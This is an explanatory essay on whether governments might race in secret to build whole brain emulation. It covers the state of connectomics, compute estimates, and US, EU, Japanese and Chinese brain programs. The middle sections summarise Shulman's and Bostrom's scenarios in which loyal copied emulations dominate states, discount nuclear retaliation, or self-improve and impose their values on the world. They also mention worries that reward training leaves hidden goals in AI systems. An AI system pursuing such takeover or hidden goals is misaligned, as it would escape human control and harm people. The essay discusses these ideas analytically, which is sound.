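# Would States Race in Secret to Build Whole Brain Emulation?

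## What is whole brain emulation, and how close is it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would reproduce a particular brain's structure and causal workings in software closely enough to behave as that brain would. Popular writing often calls it uploading. An emulation is one running copy of such a brain, human unless stated otherwise. Nobody has yet emulated any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons.

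*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), by two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the standard statement of the idea. It proposes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact, and copying is also why the technology matters politically. A state that could run as many copies of its best engineers as its computers allowed might pull ahead of its rivals, and a rival that expected this might hurry to develop the technology first.

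### From brain to software

The work starts with recording and mapping a brain. To record from a living animal, researchers insert electrodes that detect spikes, the electrical pulses by which most neurons signal, or they engineer neurons to carry a protein that glows when the cell is active and film the glow through a microscope. To map a dead animal's brain, they fix it with chemicals, cut it into sections some tens of nanometers thick, image every section with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one section to the next. People then proofread the tracing, because the software splits single neurons in two and fuses separate ones. The resulting map of the neurons in a brain (or part of one) and the synapses, or junctions, between them is called a connectome, and the field that makes these maps is called connectomics.

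The next step is to build the model. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a digital neuron as a formula that turns incoming signals into firing. Adjustable numbers in the formula set properties such as how fast the cell recovers after a spike and how strong each synapse is. Even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers. The wiring map helps set some of them, and modelers fit others by adjusting the values until the digital neurons fire as the recorded ones did.

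Then a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings so that the brain can sense and move. The computing requirements for a human brain are large but no longer implausible. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates them at one to three petabytes of memory and about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations a second. Memory and the links between chips limit such machines more than arithmetic does.

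The 2008 roadmap divided the work slightly differently, into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to estimate most of what the model needs from the scan. Current accounts treat recording living brains as a separate step, because a scan of dead tissue has turned out to leave much about the model undetermined.

### Emulating a brain and imitating its behavior

A program can act like a person without working like a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom drew the line with a small piece of mathematics. Suppose a system has an internal state $x(t)$ that changes with its inputs $I$ and produces an output $O(t)$:

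$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A second system, with state $X(t)$ and update rule $F$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if $F = f$ as well, up to a one-to-one relabeling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do.

The strict version is unattainable for brains. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a brain and its model grow until the two behave differently. But real brains are noisy too, and people remain themselves despite the noise. The roadmap therefore suggests a weaker standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

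*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a hypothetical language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. But imitation may be all that an employer or an army wants, which would weaken every argument for racing toward emulation.

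Lifelike movement doesn't prove that a simulation is an emulation either. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one. But worms have no legs, and all the learning took place in the translator, so a randomly wired network could have worked just as well in place of the worm's. The team built it as a warning and did not consider it an emulation.

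### Why a connectome is not an emulation

A connectome can be written as a large table of numbers. Each entry $A_{ij}$ counts the synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and some versions add a sign for whether the connection excites or inhibits. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a review of the field, call such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding what a nervous system does, and describe a simulation built on wiring alone as "a twin of the wiring". Synapse counts do not directly give synaptic strength. The map also omits the properties that make one cell fire more readily than another, the chemicals that shift whole circuits from one mode to another, and the activity of glia, the non-neuronal cells that help regulate synapses. Because it records one brain at one moment, it cannot supply the rules by which experience rewires that brain.

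Wiring alone can reproduce more of a fly's brain activity than skeptics might guess. In 2024, a group at Berkeley published a model that gave every neuron in the fruit fly's brain identical properties. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the group set the strength of each connection by multiplying its value in the signed connectome by a single constant, found by trial and error. When the model's taste neurons received simulated sugar, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, as Schons notes, and the model could not fly, court or learn. It is a partial brain emulation, meaning that it captures only some of a brain's workings. The virtual flies that drew public attention in 2026 are also partial. Philip Shiu of Eon Systems, which had announced an "uploaded" fly, conceded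 in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was not a full copy.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) also note, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, that microscopy can now capture the wiring of entire nervous systems, but nobody can yet measure the dynamics of every neuron and synapse in the same circuit. Theoretical work summarized in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* suggests that one wiring diagram is compatible with many different patterns of activity, though recordings from even a small share of the neurons can narrow the possibilities. Emulation therefore needs recordings from living brains as well as scans of sliced ones.

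The most direct test comes from the worm *C. elegans*, whose connectome researchers have had since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. They then used a model built from the wiring to predict the responses. Pairs with stronger predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but across all pairs, the predicted sizes were less accurate than simply guessing the average response each time ($R^2 < 0$). Adjusting the strength and sign of every known connection to fit the measured responses improved the predictions, but the fit was still poor.

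Part of the trouble is that neurons also signal outside the synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* describes this "wireless" signaling as widespread in all nervous systems. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms with defective signaling of this type, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. The experiment was limited because the worms could not move and the engineered strain was less active than wild worms, and a better model might predict more from the same map. Still, this is one of the smallest nervous systems anyone has mapped in full, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for four decades without producing an emulation. A complete human connectome would be very valuable to science, but it would not give a government a digital workforce.

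### What the 2008 roadmap asked for

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap defines successive levels of success. The first three are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, none of which counts as an emulation. The next level is a model that produces basic brain states such as sleep and waking. It is followed by a model with the full range of human behavior and learning capacity, and then by one that resembles a particular individual and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The roadmap mostly leaves aside the highest levels, which concern whether the emulation could hold a human job, whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

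A state racing to copy a star physicist would have to reach the individual rung of the ladder, an emulation of that particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic instead, because modelers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. A generic emulation might be able to learn physics, but it would not start out knowing any.

The roadmap's central assumption is that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. A builder would need to know the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This works only if brains have what physicists call scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Computers have it, so an emulator of an old games console can track bits and ignore electrons. According to the roadmap, whole brain emulation would be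 infeasible if brains were like turbulent fluids, which lack scale separation, with chance molecular events constantly changing behavior.

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, experts mostly guessed that the right level for emulation lies between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. The question is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the main obstacles and treat it as one that only experiments can settle.

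### Where the field stands

In their 2025 survey, they estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly toward brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

The survey's short companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), names the need for more and better experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No experiment has recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any organism, whether the threshold for "whole brain" is 90 percent of neurons, as in the survey's main text, or 95 percent, as in its web edition. The closest attempts have recorded about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. These recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal held still and with too few frames per second to catch individual spikes.

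The scale of what remains is easiest to see in neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Best synapse-level map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several individuals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain, both sexes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimeter of temporal cortex |

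The counts come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly count covers only the brain. With the nerve cord included, a male fly has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone really knows the human number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it. An error of several billion wouldn't matter here, because the mapped cubic millimeter is less than a millionth of a human brain.

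Computing power is well ahead of the biology. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. But the simulation reproduced very little of any particular person's brain. According to Schons, the team had to guess the wiring from one author's MRI brain scan, which cannot show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time.

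The outlook is much better for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* judges that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could be built within the decade for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That may be optimistic. The survey is meant partly to draw talent into the field, and co-author Philip Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems. No one has yet shown that a complete set of recordings and maps would be enough to emulate even a fly's brain, and finding out is one purpose of the proposed project.

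Emulating a mammal's brain would take more than additional microscopes. A laboratory can spend years imaging dead tissue, but it has to record a living brain's activity as it happens, and light does not reach far into a large brain. The best optical recordings follow about a million mouse neurons some 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a human brain would require 17.2 trillion. He does not expect whole-brain recording to be possible in mammals in the near term, so modelers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative. His optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of decades.

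### The question of a race

The people closest to the work picture governments cooperating on it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* describes a possible coalition of states, philanthropists and industry to emulate human brains, on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory funded by many governments. But governments might compete instead.

A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will finish first, so two countries that both fund brain research are not necessarily racing. A crash program is a state effort that spends heavily on several approaches at once to reach a goal years earlier, accepting that some of the money will be wasted. A safety shortcut means dropping a test, safeguard or ethical limit to save time. In emulation, that might mean skipping animal trials or running a human emulation before anyone knows whether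 it can suffer.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a state can run a crash program without a rival, and a company can cut corners without a state being involved. The fear about emulation is that they will happen together and in secret. A government would come to believe that the first human emulations would bring dominance, start a hidden crash program before a rival does, and drop its safeguards along the way. Could the prospect of emulation, which today rests on maps of fly brains and the work of a few hundred specialists, lead states to do all of this?

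## What would a government have to believe before it raced for brain emulation?

A government could race for emulation and be wrong about all of it. What matters is whether it holds five beliefs at once:

1. Human emulation is feasible soon.
2. Being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
3. The leader could keep its lead.
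4. A rival is trying, or soon will.
5. A state program would be faster than waiting for ordinary science and industry.

If a cabinet gave each of these five beliefs a 60 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, it would give all five together about an 8 percent chance ($0.6^5 \approx 0.08$). That might still be enough to act on, because the feared loss is so large. But the state could act more cheaply than by starting a crash program. It could pay people to watch the field, fund a few laboratories and spy on everyone else's.

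### Is it coming soon enough?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the timing question into a simulation. In his model, emulation has to wait until computing, scanning and brain modeling are all good enough, so its date is the latest of the three:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{computing}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{modeling}}).$$

Sandberg drew the dates at random 100,000 times from ranges he found plausible. If emulation arrives at all, the model gives a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2053 and a 50 percent chance by 2064. The chance before 2040 is 2.4 percent. He warns that the results mostly reflect his guesses. Still, Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s is earlier than three quarters of the simulated arrival dates.

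A government that accepted such dates would have no reason to hurry. It could fund neuroscience for its medical benefits and reconsider emulation in ten years. It would race only if it expected emulation much sooner, perhaps because it had misread some impressive result.

It would also need to believe that it could build emulations that learn. Most feasibility estimates assume that synapses stay fixed, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a rough analysis of costs and timing. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. A state that wants emulations to work as engineers needs ones that can learn, and these are harder to build.

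### Why the first emulations might bring dominance

The strongest case for the second belief comes from *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), written for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Shulman argued that copying would make workers much more productive as well as more numerous. A project could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the moment when it was working best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short job, deleting the copy when the job was done. Since people spend much of their time tired, distracted or asleep, he thought this might multiply output severalfold.

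That gain comes only once, but gains from training could accumulate. The project could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

Copying might also solve the problem of trust. A government could put copies of a candidate through staged temptations, inspect their software, and employ only a saved version that had passed. Every copy would start with the same loyalties, and replacing copies often would leave those loyalties little time to change. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. One superorganism could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident.

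If emulations also made the economy double every few weeks, a country that allowed all this could soon gain a "preponderance" of economic and military power over countries that did not. Other governments might drop their own restrictions to keep up. With a large enough lead, the first country could disarm the others.

Shulman also argues that emulations could weaken nuclear deterrence. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for people, but a superorganism might accept it because it could restore its lost members from saved files as it built new computers. This applies only if the emulations make the decision. If human leaders still ran the country, they would have as much to fear from retaliation as before.

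Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", argues that whether one project comes to dominate depends on how quickly machine minds go from human-level to vastly superhuman. If this took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before a second had begun. If it took decades, several projects would advance side by side and none would dominate. Emulations could trigger the fast transition by improving themselves. Shulman cites an earlier Bostrom scenario in which an emulation finds ways to raise its own intelligence, uses the gain to find more, and eventually imposes its values on the world.

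None of this would work on today's computers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centers, mainly because all its synapses must fit in memory. It would run at most about five times as fast as a person. The paper puts the world's stock at about 40 million such chips at the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else. A million copies would take about 500 times that stock. Each emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour, so an hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's.

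So the second belief would be false today even if somebody had already solved all the biology. If it stayed false, emulation would be one valuable technology among many. Governments might subsidize it, as they do chip factories, but they could accept coming second.

### Would the lead last?

A lead can matter in proportion to how fast the leader is growing. If two countries follow the same path and one is ahead by a time $L$, while capability doubles every $D$, the leader's advantage is

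$$R = 2^{L/D}.$$

A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every four weeks.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) apply this reasoning to AI. They doubt that a lead of one generation of technology would let a great power disarm its rivals, because a country slightly behind in drones, for example, can still deter an attack with older weapons. But a project that used AI to speed up all its research might open a gap of many generations in a few months. They find leads of that length quite plausible. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States even with a good deal of help from spies.

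Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that emulation would spread too quickly for this. He expects the first project to be no more than about a year ahead of its competitors, because there are few ways to emulate a brain and news of how to do it would leak. The leading country might at best dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

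But Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), also expects that cheap emulations might make the world economy double every few weeks. At that rate, even a lead of a few months would be overwhelming. The two views are consistent only if fast growth starts late, as it does in Hanson's scenario. There, the first emulations cost more than the workers they might replace, and many firms and countries have emulations by the time they are cheap enough to transform an economy.

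Shulman's answer is that a project could set its emulations to work on making emulations cheaper. He has described the process with a small equation,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s),$$

where $s$ is the research done so far, $h$ is the amount of computing hardware and $e(s)$ is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. If $e$ rises in proportion to $s$, research grows exponentially, and a government that supplied ten times the hardware would make it grow ten times as fast. If $e$ soon levels off because the easy improvements run out, research proceeds at a constant pace and followers have time to close most of the gap. Hanson expects the easy improvements to run out. There is no direct evidence on this, since nobody has an emulation to improve.

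Hanson also doubts that copying would produce the loyalty that Shulman's case depends on. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) observes that strong loyalty, in nature and in human organizations, tends to hold in small groups and weaken in large ones. Values may not sit in a separate part of the mind that a project could hold constant while the rest adapts. And property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains from cooperation without shared values. An emulation could even agree, before being copied, to the terms on which each copy would end. Hanson concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than people do, but sees no reason to expect one that spans the world.

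A racing state would need only some dependable laboratories and ministries, not a coordinated group of copies that spans the world, and Hanson grants that copies of one highly trained worker would find it a bit easier to coordinate. His stronger objection is that copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge them again. A project that kept returning to one saved version to keep its workers loyal would lose much of what they had learned, and would innovate less. Shulman suggests saving new versions after training, which would preserve what one copy learned but would not combine what many copies learned.

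Theft is a simpler threat to a lead. A finished emulation would be a file of a few petabytes, and whoever stole it would have the workforce as well as the design. Shulman himself expected the incentives for piracy to be greater than for any software today. If a government thought it could not keep its lead, it would do better to let a rival pay for the first emulation and then copy it, so it would fund spying before brain imaging.

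### Is there a rival, and would money save time?

A government without a rival might still want emulations, but it could build them slowly and keep its safeguards. Today's visible field of a few hundred specialists would give a government little to worry about, but its small size would not much reassure one that suspected a hidden program. If that government started a small program as a precaution, its rival might take the program as proof of a race.

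The fifth belief depends on the kind of work that remains. Imaging is easy to divide, since twice as many microscopes can image a brain in about half the time. Discovery is harder to divide. Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before.

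Waiting can also save a lot of money. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. A state that had hired those proofreaders would have spent most of its budget on labor that AI is quickly replacing.

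So a government that believed every claim except the fifth would wait, train specialists and buy the tools once they were cheap. It would fear its rival's program but have no useful way to get ahead of it.

### Which technology comes last?

Whether hurrying makes sense also depends on which of scanning, brain modeling or computing power is solved last, because that sets the date of the first emulation. The idea grew out of a debate about AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the forecast that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI. They argued, as Sandberg summarized in *Why early singularities are softer*, that if software proves harder than hardware, the breakthrough will come later but more suddenly, because powerful computers will already be available. Sandberg added that the same applies to brain emulations.

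Suppose computing power is the last obstacle to brain emulation. Scientists already know how to scan and model a human brain, but only the largest machines can run the result. The first emulation takes up a whole supercomputer, and further copies have to wait for more chips. Emulations of smaller animals would have worked years earlier, giving everyone plenty of warning. Entry into the field would be gradual, and many others could follow the first. The country with the most chips would have an advantage, but the first to switch on an emulation might gain little beyond prestige.

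If brain modeling comes last, the hardware will have had time to become cheap. Suppose computers could have run an emulation $w$ years before anyone knew how to build one, and the price of computing halves every $h$ years. Then the money that would have paid for one emulation at the start of that wait pays for $2^{w/h}$ at the end. If prices halve every two years, a ten-year wait gives 32 copies and a twenty-year wait about 1,000. Sandberg's simulation produced a surplus below 1,000 copies per million dollars in half of its runs, but the surplus reached billions in some, a result he was reluctant to take seriously.

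A small lead could matter greatly in that world, and success might come with hardly any warning, after decades of apparent failure had led society to dismiss the field. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on emulation, uses an analogy to explain why success could be so sudden. If an advanced civilization kept its technology locked up nearby, people slowly learning to pick the locks would get nothing for years and then everything at once. Evolution has already designed the brain, and emulation would in effect steal the design.

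This case gives the most reason to worry about a race, but it is also the one in which a crash program is least likely to help. The missing piece might be an insight, and more funding can't determine when someone will have it. The insight might also be short enough to leak in a single document, and rivals with their own scans and computers could use it at once. A state could therefore gain an enormous advantage but have very little time to use it.

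If scanning comes last, money matters much more, and the race would favor those who can pay for large facilities. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain with current electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve its synapses, might reduce that to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion if engineers can combine the best existing parts. To finish in three months instead of a year, a state would need about four times as many microscopes and workers, and chemical preparation would still take several weeks regardless of spending. Sandberg notes that a few scanned brains might then serve as templates for many emulations, so the winner's choice of whom to scan would matter a great deal.

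### Which case does the evidence resemble?

The 2025 evidence looks most like the case in which brain modeling comes last. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomes of ever-larger brains are becoming feasible. But nobody can yet reliably infer from these maps what the neurons do.

Experts disagree about what is missing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* points to a shortage of experimental data. Carboncopies (2025), a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, wrote in its December newsletter that data collection is no longer the only problem, because researchers now also struggle to build working models from their data and to check them. In Sandberg's scheme, both problems belong to modeling, which includes experiments and validation.

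If modelers mainly lack measurements, a government can buy them, for example by funding labs to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and record how they change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Each batch of neurons would still need one to three months to mature, and nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. If modelers lack a theory, more money might not help much.

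The order could still change. In Sandberg's main simulation, computing came last in 56 percent of the successful runs, modeling in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When he used a different historical record of computer prices, modeling came last in 51 percent and computing in 32 percent. Scanning could also become the obstacle again at human scale. The survey's trend reaches about a dollar per neuron around 2030, and at that price a human connectome would still cost roughly $100 billion.

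There is also not yet enough cheap hardware to run many human emulations. If somebody solved brain modeling next year, a shortage of chips would make the first human emulations few and expensive, giving other countries time to respond. If modeling takes until the 2050s while computing keeps getting cheaper, thousands of copies could follow the first success. Slow progress in neuroscience gives governments little reason to race now, but it could make a later race much more abrupt.

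## How do governments justify their national brain programs?

A government that wanted to know whether a rival was working toward emulation could start with the rival's public announcements. The United States, the European Union, Japan and China all run, or have run, large civilian brain programs. Armed forces and spy agencies also fund brain research for their own reasons. A secret aim would not appear in a published plan. But officials who need money have good reason to mention a foreign threat whenever one sounds believable, so when they don't mention one, that is some evidence that they had no believable threat to cite.

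| Program | Dates | Public money | Stated aims | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US BRAIN Initiative | since 2013 | $680 million in 2023, $429 million in 2026 | tools for studying brains, treatments for brain disorders | grantees deposit data in shared archives |
| EU Human Brain Project | 2013 to 2023 | about €607 million, two thirds of it from the EU | brain simulation, medicine, brain-like computing | shared online, with controls on human data |
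| Japan's Brain/MINDS | 2014 to 2024, then a successor | about 40 billion yen planned | maps of the marmoset brain, brain disease | marmoset atlases public |
| China Brain Project | in national plans since 2016, main grants since 2021 | about 5 billion yuan for 2021 to 2025 | cognition, brain disease, brain-inspired intelligence | sharing by default, except for secrets and security |

### The American program

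President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013. Its largest funder is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research. NIH's plan for the initiative's second decade, *Inventing the Future* (2025), begins by stating that a third of Americans live with a chronic brain disorder, at an estimated cost of $1.5 trillion a year. The plan's four priorities are to link NIH's databases, develop therapies that act on particular circuits, speed up research on the human brain, and encourage "NeuroAI", an exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI. NIH supports NeuroAI because a brain runs on 15 to 20 watts and adapts easily, so its principles might lead to more efficient and flexible machines. The plan does not mention rival states or emulation.

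The database work comes closest to what an emulation program would need. NIH's archives hold nearly 12 petabytes in nine repositories. NIH wants researchers to be able to search them together and compare wiring maps with cell types, recorded activity and behavior. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a combined database is the last step before a working model. That database would describe one brain in full, while NIH's data is partial and comes from many animals and people. NIH also funds connectomics directly. In 2023 it committed about $150 million over five years to BRAIN CONNECTS, which develops methods for mapping whole mammalian brains.

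The US government presumably doesn't see its BRAIN Initiative as a contest with other countries, since it hasn't protected the program's budget. Funding fell from a peak of $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Congress raised it to $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). But $195 million of that came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that gave the program ten years of extra money, ending with fiscal 2026. If Congress renews only the rest, the program will have about $234 million, roughly a third of its peak.

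In the spring of 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million to fill the gap, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. House Appropriations Committee Democrats note in a summary that the House's 2027 spending bill has no Cures Act money. In late November the Senate was proposing an extra $500 million for NIH as a whole, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' newsletter, *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026).

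The program has also lost both of the NIH institute directors who jointly ran it. One post has had only an acting director since June 2024, and the Trump administration removed the other director, Walter Koroshetz, in late 2025. Koroshetz later told The Transmitter that projects of this kind were in jeopardy. Joshua Sanes, a Harvard neurobiologist, guessed that the United States would not reach the new plan's goals within ten years if politics continued on the same course. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reported that researchers were still complaining in September 2026, this time about having only a month to apply for a new grant.

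A simpler explanation for the cuts than a secret program is that brain research was caught up in wider cuts and disputes over American science, and that nobody with power over the budget considered it vital to national security. A government could cut its open program while funding a hidden one, but the hidden program would need the same trained people, and Eve Marder of Brandeis University described colleagues struggling to keep their laboratories open.

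### Europe's promise to simulate a brain

The European Union once funded a project that sounded like emulation. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in a 2009 talk that scientists could build a model of a human brain within ten years. He later led the proposal for the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose in January 2013 as one of two flagship research programs. The plan was to spend more than €1 billion over a decade on simulating the brain in supercomputers to understand it, treat its diseases and design computers that work more like it. EU rules limited the money to civilian uses.

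Simulation soon became the most disputed part of the Human Brain Project. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. They thought its aims were too narrow and its management opaque, and many doubted that anyone knew enough to simulate a whole brain. In a 2015 report, a mediator largely agreed with them. The project replaced its three-man executive board, which included Markram, and turned toward building shared tools.

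Markram's separate Swiss program, Blue Brain, published its best-known model that same year. It covered about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimeter of rat cortex. The modelers built it from samples of cells and statistical rules for connecting them, so it was a partial brain emulation of a typical piece of rat cortex, not a copy of any one rat's wiring.

When the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, it left detailed brain atlases, computing tools and an online research service called EBRAINS. It also left models of individual patients' brains, which surgeons are testing as a way to find where epileptic seizures begin. These models treat whole patches of brain tissue as single units, which is far too coarse for an emulation.

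The episode is the closest thing to a test of whether a state-backed program to simulate a brain would set off a race. The field's most ambitious promise had public money and wide publicity, yet no other government started a crash program to simulate a human brain first. When the promise ran into trouble, Europe's funders lowered the goal, which is easier to do when nobody fears that a rival will succeed. However, the science of 2013 was so far from emulation that this was a weak test.

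Japan has since adopted a more modest version of the goal. Its first program, Brain/MINDS, mapped the brain of the marmoset, a small, social monkey, mainly to help study psychiatric and neurological disease. The successor program aims to build a "digital brain", meaning mathematical models that reproduce brain activity and how disease disrupts it, to find treatments for conditions such as dementia. Such models can be useful for this without behaving like a person or having anyone's memories.

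### The White House's moonshot

The most prominent recent proposal for mapping brains is in the White House's *Science: A New Golden Age*, a plan for reorganizing American research. Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, published it on July 21, 2026.

The chapter on how the government funds science uses brain mapping as an example of work that existing institutions do badly. Kratsios argues that mapping a mammal's brain takes a stable team of engineers, while university labs depend on students and short grants. Companies are not suited to it either, because a brain map is a public good and no single firm could capture enough of the benefit. He proposes a new kind of organization, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has started a program called X-Labs to fund full-time research teams outside universities, paying them as they reach agreed milestones.

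Kratsios suggests that federal money, matched by philanthropists, could build "moonshot infrastructure" that makes connectomes cheap, as the Human Genome Project did for DNA sequencing. A "hypothetical X-Lab" might then map the circuits for reward and motivation in several small mammals. His reasons are that doctors could use the maps to study depression, addiction and autism, and that AI developers would gain a "biological reference architecture", a natural example of how a brain restrains its impulses and ties short-term behavior to long-term goals. The suggestion has no budget or deadline.

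A strategic case for brain mapping would belong in the next chapter, on securing American dominance in critical technologies. Kratsios argues there that the country cannot lead in everything, so it should press ahead in some technologies, stop adversaries from dominating others, and leave the less important ones to its partners. He writes about AI, semiconductors, nuclear energy and biotechnology, but never mentions brain mapping. The closest he comes to neuroscience is a retinal implant whose developers had to run their trials in Europe.

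The budget memorandum in the annex is more revealing, since it tells agencies what to favor in their 2028 requests. It lists six national missions: AI (through the Genesis Mission), quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors. Neuroscience appears only in a list of biological sciences that deserve basic research, and the memorandum asks agencies to favor the physical sciences and engineering. But it also encourages them to fund teams of ten to a hundred people on the X-Labs model, so a brain-mapping project could still get money that way.

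It would be easy to move brain mapping into the dominance chapter. Kratsios uses the Human Genome Project there too, this time as proof that Washington can create a whole industry. He writes that $3.8 billion of federal money led to an estimated $796 billion of economic activity. An official who wanted to present connectomes as a strategic technology could make the same comparison, though Kratsios had not done so as of July 2026.

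### Where the idea came from

Kratsios took the AI argument from *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal that Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne published in August 2025 with the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers shape today's systems partly with reward signals, for example by having people rate the answers. Marblestone and Payne worry that this changes a system's behavior but leaves hidden goals in place. Mammals also learn from rewards, but structures deep in their brains produce several reward signals, which sometimes compete. These signals push many species toward bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has completely mapped the circuits behind them in any mammal. Marblestone and Payne argue that a map would give AI researchers a working design to learn from.

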